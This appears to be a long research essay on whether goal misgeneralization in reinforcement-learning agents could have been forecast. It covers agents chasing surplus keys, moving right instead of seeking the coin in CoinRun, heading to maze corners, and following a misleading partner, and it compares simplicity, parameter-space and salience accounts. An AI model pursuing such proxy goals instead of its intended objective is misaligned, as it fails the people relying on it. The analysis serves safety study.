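In a test maze, collecting a surplus key wastes time, and discounting determines how much reward the agent loses by doing so. Suppose the agent already has a key and the last chest is 10 steps away. If it goes straight there, the reward is worth 0.999^10, or 99.0 per cent of its full value. If it first makes a 50-step detour for a surplus key, the reward is worth 0.999^60, or 94.2 per cent. The detour therefore reduces the chest's discounted reward by about 5 per cent.

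Even several detours reduce the return only slightly. In a maze with six keys and three chests, an agent might open two chests promptly but then spend 150 steps collecting the three surplus keys before opening the third. The delay would reduce the value of the last reward by about 14 per cent, which is less than 5 per cent of the total for the three chests. An agent would have to reach every chest about 690 steps late to lose half its discounted return.

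Given these figures, delay alone is unlikely to explain a much lower return in the test, and it wouldn't lower the return at all if the graph of returns shows undiscounted totals. The agent must have left chests unopened, or the levels must have contained fewer chests it could open. The agent gave up all the remaining rewards in episodes where it chased the keys in the inventory display, so those episodes could account for some of the loss.

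Barnett's reason, that collecting extra keys loses the agent little reward, explains how key collecting could survive training. It doesn't explain why the agent learned to collect them, because an agent that collected only the keys it needed would have done at least as well. Something else must make the agent more likely to learn the wrong goal than the right one.

Adding surplus keys to the training mazes, with everything else unchanged, could separate this account from reward frequency. The agent would find keys more often, so a simple count of events predicts that it would collect them more eagerly. But collecting the surplus keys would waste time, so this account predicts that the agent would collect keys less eagerly, at least after enough training. The ratio of keys to chests matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests almost useless for telling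 the two goals apart, whereas most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests do distinguish them.

If the penalty is only a few per cent, an agent could take a long time to learn to leave surplus keys alone. A designer could speed up the learning by discounting more steeply. If each step multiplied later rewards by 0.99 instead of 0.999, a 50-step detour would reduce the discounted reward by about 39 per cent.

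### Attraction to the image of a key

Neither account explains why the agent tried to reach keys in its own inventory. An agent whose goal was to own more keys would gain nothing from this, because it already had them. The mistake suggests that the actor had learned to move toward anything that looks like a key.

A convolutional network could easily learn this, since a key in the display can activate the same filters as a key in the maze. In training, the agent usually had a chest nearby and could use its keys quickly, so the display probably seldom contained several keys at once. In the test mazes, the display could fill up with keys, which the agent had had little chance to learn to ignore.

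The evidence for this is weak, since Koch and colleagues say only that the mistake happened occasionally, not whether it began while there were still keys in the maze. The mistake could also be a failure of capability, in which the agent could no longer tell which parts of the screen it could walk to. A simple test would be to draw keys in the display before the agent has collected any. If the agent headed for them, the image alone would be enough to attract it.

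An attraction to the image of a key is compatible with both other accounts. Frequent reward and little downside concern why the agent collected keys at all, while the inventory mistake concerns what it treated as a key. A full forecast would need to cover both questions, because an agent that counts its keys and one that chases pictures of keys behave alike until the inventory display fills up.

### Shields and a misleading partner

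Shah and colleagues describe two other agents that kept pursuing a means to the reward after it had stopped being useful. The first, in the shield game, was trained in 25-step episodes and kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

The idea that agents pursue a proxy because the true reward is sparse explains this case poorly. The game starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Apples earn points immediately, while shields help only later, if at all, so the true reward is frequent and easy to find.

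Appearance doesn't explain it either. The network received the grid as layers of yes-or-no values, so shields had no colour or shape to set them apart from apples. It also received the inventory count as a number, so there were no pictures of shields in the inventory for the agent to chase.

A much better explanation is that an agent that always preferred shields lost little reward in training, because the 25-step episodes usually ended before the monsters were gone. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length and evaluated eight, leaving out the best and the worst. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on 100- or 200-step episodes collected shields only about as often as an agent that moved at random.

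A forecaster could have used this account before the run. By playing the game with a simple hand-written policy, they could have estimated when the monsters usually disappear and predicted that training episodes must last well beyond that point to prevent the failure. They could have predicted when the wrong goal can survive, but not how strongly the agent will prefer shields with 25-step episodes.

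The second agent learned in a three-dimensional world where it had to visit five coloured spheres in the right order. The order changed between episodes, and the agent didn't know it in advance. The agent received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could see the rewards it had received. In training, it sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order and might disappear partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

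Shah and colleagues then paired this agent with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent still followed its partner, collecting repeated penalties and doing far worse than a random policy, although nobody had designed the environment to produce this failure.

All three accounts can explain this result, so it does little to show which is right. The agent can stay close to its partner at every step but is rewarded only at the spheres, so following is the denser goal. Following also never reduced the agent's reward in training, because the partner was always right. And the network could probably use the partner's position easily, because it was also trained to predict where the partner was relative to the agent. The designers knew all of these facts before the run. Variations on the experiment could do more to distinguish the accounts. Training without the extra prediction task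 would test whether that task contributed, and including some unreliable partners would mean that following sometimes reduced the agent's reward.

The exact goal is uncertain here too. The agent may have learned to stay near its partner, or to visit the spheres in whatever order the partner demonstrated. In the test, the partner never disappeared, so both goals led to the same path. If the misleading partner left halfway through, an agent with the second goal would keep visiting the spheres in the wrong order.

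Another of Shah and colleagues' examples shows that a system can keep taking a step toward a goal when the step is no longer needed, even if it learned without rewards. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of sums that each contained two unknown values, which the model had to ask for before answering. It then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to work out 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was. None of the examples had shown a sum that required no questions. Because Gopher learned this from a prompt, the cause may differ from that in the agents trained with rewards.

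The table shows what each account could have predicted about the agents from facts available before training.

| Outcome | Reward frequency | Low cost in training | Appearance or ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent collects surplus keys | Predicts it only with an added rule about reliability | Allows it, but also allows the intended goal | Doesn't explain why keys matter |
| Agent chases keys in the inventory display | Doesn't predict it | Doesn't predict it | Predicts it if the agent responds to the shape of a key |
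| Agent collects shields after the monsters have gone | Doesn't predict it | Allows it after 25-step training and predicts less of it after longer training | Doesn't predict it |
| Agent follows a misleading partner | Predicts it | Allows it, but also allows the intended goal | Makes it more likely, because of the extra prediction task |

Only the first row has a forecast published before the experiment. Barnett based it mainly on how little an agent loses by seeking keys, but he also called key collecting a "simple" objective. If agents favour simpler goals, that could explain why this one learned to collect every key, even though collecting only the keys it needed would also have worked in training. However, Barnett didn't say how to measure simplicity, and "collect keys" is simpler than "open chests" only under some ways of describing the two goals.

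## Would simplicity have picked the wrong goal?

Barnett wasn't alone in calling a proxy goal simple. Other people have said the same about moving right in CoinRun and about going to the corner of the maze, but they have meant at least four different things by it:

- The policy uses few distinct actions, as "always press right" does.
- The policy has a short description. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the policy in a given programming language.
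- Many settings of the network's weights produce the policy, so it takes up a large share of parameter space, the space of all possible weights.
- The policy needs only a short causal story about where rewards come from.

These measures don't always rank goals in the same order, so anyone who uses simplicity to predict a goal has to choose among them.

### Few distinct actions

When the team behind the CoinRun experiment announced their results in 2021, they suggested that the agent preferred going to the end of the level because this was simple in terms of actions, since it only had to move as far right as possible. They suggested the same explanation for the agent that went to the top right corner of the maze.

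The explanation works well for CoinRun. Every successful agent has to jump over obstacles and dodge monsters, whatever its goal. An agent that moves right needs little else, while one that seeks the coin must also detect it and turn left when the coin is behind the agent. Moving right is also simpler than heading for the end wall if we count actions, because stopping at a wall takes another action and a rule for when to use it. The result of the permeable-wall test fits this. If the team held this view before they ran that test, they could have used it to predict the result correctly, though they didn't present it as a forecast.

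The explanation fails in the maze. The route can turn in any direction, so an agent has to use all four directions whether it is looking for the corner or the cheese. In the training mazes, the two agents would make the same moves. One reader of the 2021 announcement objected that finding the corner seems much more complex than always moving right.

The announcement had grouped both cases as "action space proxies". By 2022, Langosco and colleagues had dropped that label but kept the broader idea that agents favour simpler features. However, one of the two papers they cited for this idea measures how often random networks compute a function, which is unrelated to the number of actions.

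### Short descriptions

Any policy that solves the maze needs a target and a method for finding routes to it. The method can be the same for both goals, so one policy can be shorter than the other only if its target is shorter to describe.

Which target has the shorter description depends on the programming language. A standard theorem shows that switching from one general-purpose language to another changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. This amount hardly matters for very complex objects. But the descriptions of a corner and a piece of cheese may differ by only a few bits, and the translating program could be thousands of bits long, so the theorem doesn't settle which is simpler.

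Suppose a maze has 121 cells, and the network receives three layers that mark the walls, the mouse and the cheese. If the programming language has a command for finding the marked cell in a layer, a program can specify the cheese by choosing one of the three layers, which takes about 1.6 bits. Choosing one fixed cell out of 121 takes about 6.9 bits, so the cheese is the simpler target. If the language instead numbers the cells from the corner and starts at zero by default, specifying the corner takes almost no bits, while specifying the cheese requires a search through the grid.

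English is a particularly misleading language for comparing how simple goals are. "Go to the yellow object" is five words, but a program that reads pixels has to define yellow as a range of red, green and blue values, group neighbouring pixels into an object, and ignore any yellow in the background. People who compare goals in English overlook these steps because their visual system does them automatically.

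*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes this dependence on language as the main limitation of universal induction, Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction with short programs. With finite data, someone could choose a language to fit any notion of simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the related point that every predictor a computer can run corresponds to some measure of description length. Every learning algorithm therefore favours functions that are simple by some standard. If the CoinRun agent had gone for the coin, somebody could have found a language in which that was the simplest goal.

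Description length can yield a forecast only if the forecaster fixes the description language beforehand, and the network itself is a natural place to look for that language. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that keeping the norm of a network's weights small creates a strong preference for short programs. But PPO's objective does not include the weight norm, so this result would apply to CoinRun only if training kept the norm small for some other reason.

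Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* that a broadly applicable measure of simplicity "remains elusive". They approximate a network's output along paths between data points with polynomials, and use the polynomials' effective degree as the measure of complexity. Across several tasks and architectures, this degree predicted how well networks generalized, and penalizing it during training improved results in reinforcement learning. But the method measures an existing network, so a forecaster would need to build networks that pursue each CoinRun goal before comparing the goals.

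### A causal story without the coin

In an online discussion about how reward shapes agents, one participant explained the CoinRun result as causal confusion. Moving right actually leads to the coin, which leads to the reward. Training doesn't separate the coin from moving right, so a shorter chain, in which moving right leads directly to the reward, fits the training data equally well. A bias toward short descriptions would favour the shorter chain.

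The same reasoning gives the right prediction in the corner maze, where an agent can leave out the cheese and connect the corner directly to the reward. It even fits the keys-and-chests game, if the agent leaves out the chests and connects keys to the reward.

But someone could also shorten the CoinRun chain by dropping the move to the right instead of the coin. "The coin leads to the reward" has as few parts as "moving right leads to the reward", and it is true. The argument supports moving right only because it keeps the agent's own action in the chain. That might be reasonable for an action the agent can take at any moment. Going to the corner of a maze isn't such an action, so we have no similar reason to keep the corner and drop the cheese.

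PPO also doesn't require the agent to learn a causal model. The critic comes closest to having one, because it predicts reward, and its predictions did leave out the coin. But it associated reward with the end wall rather than with moving right. The critic's input is a frame without the agent's next action, so an explanation that starts with an action can't describe what the critic learned.

### How many random networks compute a function

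In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) repeatedly filled a network with random weights and checked which function it computed. The probability of a function f, P(f), is the proportion of samples that compute it. If P(f) is high, many settings of the weights produce f, and training may be more likely to find it.

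They argued that this probability should obey a bound that earlier work had derived for a wide range of input-output maps:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is a computable approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the maximum probability, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. The bound holds because a highly probable function has a short description, which consists of the network and the function's place in a list ordered by probability. A function with no short description therefore can't be near the top of the list. The argument works only if the map from weights to functions is simple and many different weights give the same function.

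The bound only limits how probable a complex function can be. A simple function may still be rare, so knowing that "move right" is simpler than "go to the coin" doesn't prove that more networks compute it. But Valle Pérez and his co-authors note that functions found by random sampling usually lie close to the bound.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. They sampled the weights up to 10 billion times. Some functions appeared repeatedly, and all of these had low complexity by a measure based on how far a program can compress the list of 128 outputs. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula, also correlated with how often a function appeared, but the measures didn't always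 agree. They left open which measure best captures regularity in the real world.

Training doesn't choose weights at random, so it might not favour the same functions as random weights do. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network until each classified its training examples perfectly. They treated two copies as having learned the same function if they gave the same answers on a fixed set of test examples, and counted how often each function appeared. Then they used Gaussian processes to estimate how often a random network that fitted the training examples would compute each function. Gaussian processes describe random networks exactly if the layers are infinitely wide.

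The two sets of probabilities correlated strongly for several kinds of network, on data that included handwritten digits and film reviews. The optimizer and batch size had smaller but measurable effects. Training gave approximately the same results as drawing random networks and keeping those that fitted the data.

These networks could still have generalized well because of some property other than simplicity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023, final version 2025) by varying the strength of the bias toward simple functions. In networks with the tanh activation function, a wider spread of initial weights weakens this bias. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, which leaves about 2 × 10^19 functions that fit the training data perfectly.

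With a narrow spread, the function that networks learned most often was usually simpler than the correct one. With a wide spread, it was usually more complex, and the networks did much worse when the correct function was simple. Both kinds did badly when the correct function was very complex. The main trends in the trained networks could be predicted by combining the probability of each level of complexity in random networks with how well functions of that complexity fitted the data.

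This suggests an experiment for CoinRun, since designers can choose the spread of initial weights before training. If agents move right because simple functions dominate parameter space, networks with a weaker bias toward simple functions should move right less consistently. They still might not seek the coin, because they could learn something more complex than either goal.

However, the networks in these experiments learned from a fixed set of labelled examples, whereas an agent's behaviour partly determines which situations it learns from. Counting random networks also won't work directly in a game like CoinRun, because almost none of them would finish a level.

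### An attempt to guess the goals

In 2022, two participants in a summer school on AI alignment asked whether anyone could have guessed these goals. They looked for a pattern in several published cases and suspected that agents learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training.

For CoinRun, they compared "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level" with "go to the end of the level", and expected the second to require fewer neurons. But the first goal includes the second, so it is bound to be longer. The intended goal was only to get the coin, and adding the end of the level to it guaranteed this result. In a footnote, they mentioned that always moving right would also have worked in training.

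For the shield game, they compared the goal of collecting both shields and apples with more complicated goals, such as collecting shields only while monsters exist. The agent's behaviour looked most like the simpler goal. But agents trained on longer episodes largely stopped collecting shields once the monsters were gone. Episode length doesn't change the description length of either goal, so a theory based only on description length would have to predict the same goal for short and long episodes.

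Their third example was another of Shah and colleagues' games, in which an agent earns rewards by chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy keeps seven or eight alive. The agent at first chopped trees regardless of how many were left, and only later learned to stop at six or fewer. The pattern appeared across 256 training runs. The agent learned a simple policy before a more complex one, but the later policy also earned more reward, so the example doesn't show which of two equally good goals an agent would learn.

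They gave a geometric explanation, that a simpler goal should place fewer restrictions on the weights and so leave more of them free to vary. In three dimensions, fixing one coordinate leaves a plane, while fixing two leaves only a line, and a search is more likely to run into the plane. This is close to the random-network argument, although they presented it as intuition. They suggested training a few hundred copies of an agent and measuring how far the weights could vary without changing the goal. They also suggested disrupting some of the network's units, expecting complex goals to break more easily. They didn't have time to run either experiment, and they already knew the results of all three games, so their pattern didn't predict them.

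One reply suggested thinking about "kinetics rather than energetics". In chemistry, the product that forms fastest isn't always the most stable one. Similarly, the goal an agent learns may depend on which habit training strengthens first, rather than on which goal takes up the most parameter space. This is plausible for CoinRun. Once an agent earns nearly all the available reward by moving right, further training may do little to make it seek the coin. The agent could then end up moving right even if more of the successful networks would seek the coin.

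### Complexity against reward

Simplicity alone can't explain why an agent would learn a more complex goal, so more recent theories weigh a policy's complexity against how well it does in training.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, do this for networks that learn from labelled examples. They treat learning as compression, in which the learner uses bits to describe a model once and additional bits for each example the model predicts imperfectly. For N examples, the expected total is L + N × D bits, where L is the length of the model's description and D is the average number of additional bits per example. Suppose a robust model takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example. Compression favours the shortcut with fewer than 10,000 examples and the robust model with more.

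To test this, they trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour offered a simple but unreliable clue, and a watermark offered a more complex one. As the data grew, the features the networks used changed in the order the theory predicted. More data didn't always help, because with enough of it a network could learn the watermarks, which might be useless in a new setting. In that case, simplicity bias protects the intended solution by making the network less likely to learn the watermarks.

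If this formula carries over to agents, it implies that an agent in CoinRun will learn the goal with the shorter description, however many training levels it sees. The coin is always at the end of those levels, so both goals fit them equally well and the difference in D is zero. Marty and colleagues also address the problem of language by letting L depend on the learning algorithm. They estimate L by prequential coding, which measures how well a network predicts each new batch of examples after learning from the earlier ones. A function that the network learns from few examples gets a low L.

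*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar trade-off for reinforcement learning. It extends singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights can produce the same behaviour. The theory measures complexity with the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. Around a trained network's weights is a region of weights that perform almost as well. This region shrinks as the allowed drop in performance gets smaller, and λ describes how fast. If λ is 1, halving the allowed drop roughly halves the region's volume, while if λ is 10, it reduces the volume by a factor of about 1,000. A simple policy has a low λ because its weights can vary in many ways without making performance much worse.

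For an idealized learner that has seen n episodes, each policy gets a score of approximately

nG + λ log n

where G is its regret, the amount by which its average return falls short of the best possible. The learner favours the policy with the lowest score. A simple policy with high regret can therefore win at first, but a more complex policy with lower regret overtakes it at a critical number of episodes, n*, given by n*/log n* = δλ/δG. Here δλ is the difference in complexity and δG the difference in regret. If the policies have equal regret, no crossover occurs and the simpler one becomes more and more probable. A gap of only 1 in λ would make it about 10,000 times as probable after 10,000 episodes.

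Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simplified version of the corner maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues had built. The grid had 11 by 11 open cells and no inner walls. The cheese was in a random cell in a fraction α of the episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. The agents learned with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO, and had no critic.

The agents first learned to move up or left with equal probability, whatever was on the grid. Many then went reliably to the top left corner and ate the cheese if they could do so on the way. Finally, they learned to go straight to the cheese. In 25 agents trained with α at 0.6, the average LLC was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Each rise came with a sudden fall in regret, as the theory predicts.

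This is the most direct measurement so far of whether the corner is a simpler target than the cheese, but it doesn't show which is simpler in the original maze. There were no inner walls, so the agents didn't have to find routes. More importantly, the two goals earned different rewards when α was 0.6. If the cheese is always in the corner, a network that seeks the cheese can gradually change into one that seeks the corner without losing any reward. That changes the region of weights that perform equally well, which can change the LLC. A forecast for the original maze would need new measurements with α at zero.

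The formula also predicts the timing of the switch poorly, at least when applied literally. With α at 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, an agent that goes to the corner misses about 71 per cent of the randomly placed cheese, so its average return is about 0.37 below the best possible. Given that shortfall and the measured LLC gap of about 202, the formula predicts that the agent will switch to seeking cheese at around 4,600 episodes. But in the training run that Elliott and colleagues present in detail, the agent still hadn't switched after 2,000 updates, each using a batch of episodes. Even with three episodes per batch, that would be 6,000 episodes. They acknowledge that how the idealized learner relates to actual training is an open question, and they claim only that the theory predicts the direction of the changes.

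They also fitted an equation for the number of updates before agents left the first stage for the second:

−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. For α at 0.6 and γ at 0.98, this gives about 990 updates. The equation was never off by more than 9.1 per cent, but its coefficients came from the same runs, so it isn't a forecast of them. It also has a surprising feature. The team expected a higher α to strengthen the incentive to leave the first stage, yet in the equation a higher α delays the change. And with α at 0.6 or 0.7 and γ at 0.99, agents never went through the corner-seeking stage at all.

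The reader who objected to the 2021 explanation wondered whether a smaller gap in complexity would make a wrong goal easier to correct. According to the formula for n*, it would, since a smaller δλ lowers the number of episodes needed. But that number also depends on δG, which depends on how often the wrong goal loses reward, so the gap alone isn't enough to determine it.

### Agents with more than one goal

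Even with a good measure of complexity, a forecast could fail because it names only one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the maze agents from the 2022 experiments. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the agent went to the top-right corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

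A policy that combines the corner and the cheese as targets probably has a longer description than one that uses either alone. It may still be a reasonable compromise, because an agent that always went to the exact corner would have missed some of the cheese in training. But a forecast of "corner" or "cheese" would be wrong in many mazes. A useful forecast must predict which features of a maze make the agent choose one over the other.

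Similarly, no single "simplest goal" describes both the actor and the critic of the CoinRun agent, even though they shared most of their weights.

| Measure | CoinRun actor | Corner maze |
|---|---|---|
| Few distinct actions | Move right | Tie |
| Short description | Move right, in most plausible languages | Depends on the language |
| Share of parameter space | Not measured | Not measured for the original maze; the corner had a lower LLC on an open grid with some random cheese |
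| Short causal story | Move right, if the story keeps the action | Corner, if the story keeps the place |

The actor's result in CoinRun is therefore easy to reconcile with simplicity, so it is weak evidence for any one measure of simplicity. The corner maze could better distinguish between the measures, but someone must first calculate the two that depend on the network or the language.

### Turning simplicity into a forecast

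The method from the 2020 paper by Mingard and colleagues could provide such a calculation. They studied tasks with two possible answers, so the easiest version for CoinRun would predict only whether the character moves left or right:

1. Collect frames from the training levels and label each with the direction a competent player would choose. All the candidate goals agree on these frames, so the labels don't favour any of them.
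2. Collect frames from distinguishing levels, and write down the direction that each candidate goal requires.
3. For the actual network design and initial weights, estimate the probability that a random network that fits the training labels also gives each candidate's answers on the new frames.
4. Turn these estimates into probabilities that add up to 1, with some left over for "none of these", and publish them before training any agents with PPO.

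Suppose the estimates are 2^−20 for moving right and 2^−26 for seeking the coin. Ignoring other possibilities, moving right is 64 times as probable, so its forecast probability is 0.985. The forecast scores about 0.02 if the agent moves right and about 4.2 if it seeks the coin. If the estimates were off by six bits, the two goals could be equally probable. Rough measures, such as the number of words in a description, are far too imprecise for this purpose.

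An agent can pursue the coin and still make a few wrong moves, so requiring a perfect match on hundreds of frames would rule out many networks that seek the coin. The forecaster could instead use a few clear cases or accept near matches, but would have to decide this in advance.

The calculation treats the agent as if it learned from labelled frames. A forecast could therefore be wrong because the calculation fails even for networks trained that way, or because reinforcement learning works differently. To tell which, the forecaster could also train networks to imitate the labels. If these networks behaved as predicted but the PPO agents didn't, the error would probably come from how reinforcement learning proceeds, for example from which habits it strengthens first.

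The critic would need its own calculation, with labels for how soon the reward will come. In the last frames of a training level, the coin and the wall are both signs that the reward is close. Counting actions doesn't distinguish them, and their English descriptions are equally short. Which is simpler depends on how easily the network can pick out each one from the pixels.

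## Would feature salience have picked the wrong goal?

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin and the end wall always appeared together, so they predicted reward equally well. A network might still learn to use one of them because it is easier to pick out from the pixels. Salience is how easily a given network picks up a feature from its input. It differs from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates reward in training.

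Most evidence about salience comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns to label inputs correctly. There, a feature's predictivity is the share of training examples in which it indicates the correct label. Salience is harder to define, and researchers have measured it in several ways.

### What an untrained network already detects

Even before training, when a network's weights are random, its layers carry information about the image it is shown. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used this to measure the salience of features in an untrained network. They showed the network images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, then trained a simple linear classifier, called a decoder, to identify each feature from the activity of the network's later layers. The more accurately the decoder identified a feature, the more salient they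 could consider it for that network.

In untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks, colour was easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Hermann and Lampinen next trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was still easier to decode than shape, and shape easier than texture. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that examining untrained networks could be a way to predict, with little compute, which features a model will use.

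A forecaster needs this kind of measurement, but the evidence for it is limited. The experiment compared only two pairs of features, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. It also measured what the trained networks represented, which may differ from what determined their answers.

Another of their experiments directly measured how much networks relied on each of two features, using inputs of 32 yes-or-no values. Half of the values carried a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried one that required a more complex computation. The complex feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy one even when it matched only 80 per cent of the time.

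Hermann and Lampinen also found that training could make the feature a model didn't rely on harder to decode than it was at the start, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly. Trinh and colleagues found little sign of the coin in the later features of a trained CoinRun agent, but the coin could likewise have been easy to detect before training suppressed it.

### How large a network each cue needs

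In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple objects whose colour, shape, scale and orientation all indicated the same label. They then tested the networks on images where the cues disagreed. For example, if small objects, triangles and blue objects had belonged to three different classes in training, the label a network gave a small blue triangle would show which cue it used.

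They trained three very different network designs, each with 10 sets of initial weights. All three relied overwhelmingly on colour. The convolutional network also relied somewhat on scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

To explain this order, Scimeca and colleagues trained convolutional networks of different sizes on one cue at a time and looked for the smallest network that could learn each cue with less than 1 per cent error.

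| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

They use the number of parameters to approximate Kolmogorov complexity and connect it to the bound from Valle Pérez and colleagues. This measure uses the network's own design as the description language, so salience and simplicity overlap here. The measure also avoids the problem of comparing goals in English, since anyone can count parameters.

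However, Scimeca and colleagues used the counts to explain preferences they had already observed. They also measured how far they could shift a network's weights before retraining led it to a different cue, and this measure put shape ahead of scale. A forecaster who had chosen it would have predicted the wrong order for those two cues.

Their list of cues could also be incomplete. In a second experiment, networks trained on photographs of faces perfectly classified images like those in training, but age, gender and ethnicity together didn't account for the networks' accuracy. The networks had probably found a cue that nobody had labelled.

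### When salience beats predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) directly controlled salience, which they call availability, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated data from two hidden features and mixed both into a list of 100 numbers, multiplying one feature by a larger factor than the other. They compared how much a network relied on the more amplified feature with how much a statistically optimal classifier would.

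When the features were equally predictive, networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias.

The effect also appeared in images. The colours of a circle and a square each indicated the label, and the researchers varied the shapes' sizes. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. In photographs of birds on misleading backgrounds, networks identified the birds better when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took away the background's colour.

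Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the factor that amplifies the feature and μ is a number that increases with its predictivity. A predictivity of 90 per cent gives a μ of about 1.28, and 80 per cent gives about 0.84, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature's amplification is more than about 1.52 times as large. If both features are equally predictive, the network is always more sensitive to the more amplified one, a bias that linear networks don't have.

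The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity. The rule is therefore a better guide to which feature the network is biased toward than to how strong that bias is.

In CoinRun, the coin and the end wall were about equally predictive at the end of a level, so the predicted goal would depend on *a*. But Hermann and colleagues set *a* themselves when they generated their data. A forecaster would have to measure an equivalent for a coin in a video game, and there is still no standard way to do that.

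Work from 2026 makes this difficulty clearer without resolving it:

- *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts the distinction between predictivity and availability but describes availability as much harder to define mathematically. Its own measure is specific to parity features, which depend on whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even.
- *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one input changes a network's output on another. The measure rose when the shortcut was more strongly correlated with the true label, so it doesn't fully separate salience from predictivity. It could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.
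- *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field lacks a unified definition of a shortcut feature, and argues that any definition has to compare two features.

### The yellow line and the yellow gem

One goal misgeneralization experiment seems well suited to testing a theory of salience. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random places in a maze, so no location could serve as a proxy. They then gave it a choice between a red line, which had the same shape as the original goal, and a yellow gem, which had the same colour. Excluding occasions when it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent took the gem 89 per cent of the time in a sample of 102.

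This result fits the claim that colour is more salient than shape. The experiments from 2020 and 2021 had already found this ranking in several kinds of network, so someone could have used them to predict the result. Langosco and colleagues don't report making such a prediction.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

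They first found that the game can erase the line or the gem when it shrinks each maze from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When the objects remained visible, they covered only one to four pixels. The original line was also a slightly different yellow from the gem.

As a rough calculation, suppose the two objects disappear independently, and an agent with no preference goes to whichever one it can see, choosing at random when it can see both or neither. That agent would take the gem 65 per cent of the time. Disappearing lines therefore wouldn't fully explain the 89 per cent result, but they make that result much weaker evidence of a preference for colour.

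Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze, always 5 by 5 and without dead ends, in which both objects stayed visible and had exactly matching colours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed and tested each one on the same 1,000 new levels. An agent heading for one object will sometimes step on the other by accident. When the second object was invisible, this happened about 20 per cent of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference.

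Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because in ordinary colour terms green matches the yellow target no better than red does.

### Red, green and blue channels

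Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue channel. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other.

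The table works out what each kind of agent would see on a black background.

| Choice | Agent that relies on the red channel | Agent that relies on the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Sees both, and the line looks just like the training target | Sees only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both, and the line looks just like the training target |

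An agent that relies on the green channel would choose the gem over a red line and seem to care about colour. With the same goal, it could then choose a green line over the gem and seem to care about shape. Shape may still matter to this agent, since the green line and the gem are equally bright in the green channel, but the channel determines which objects it can compare.

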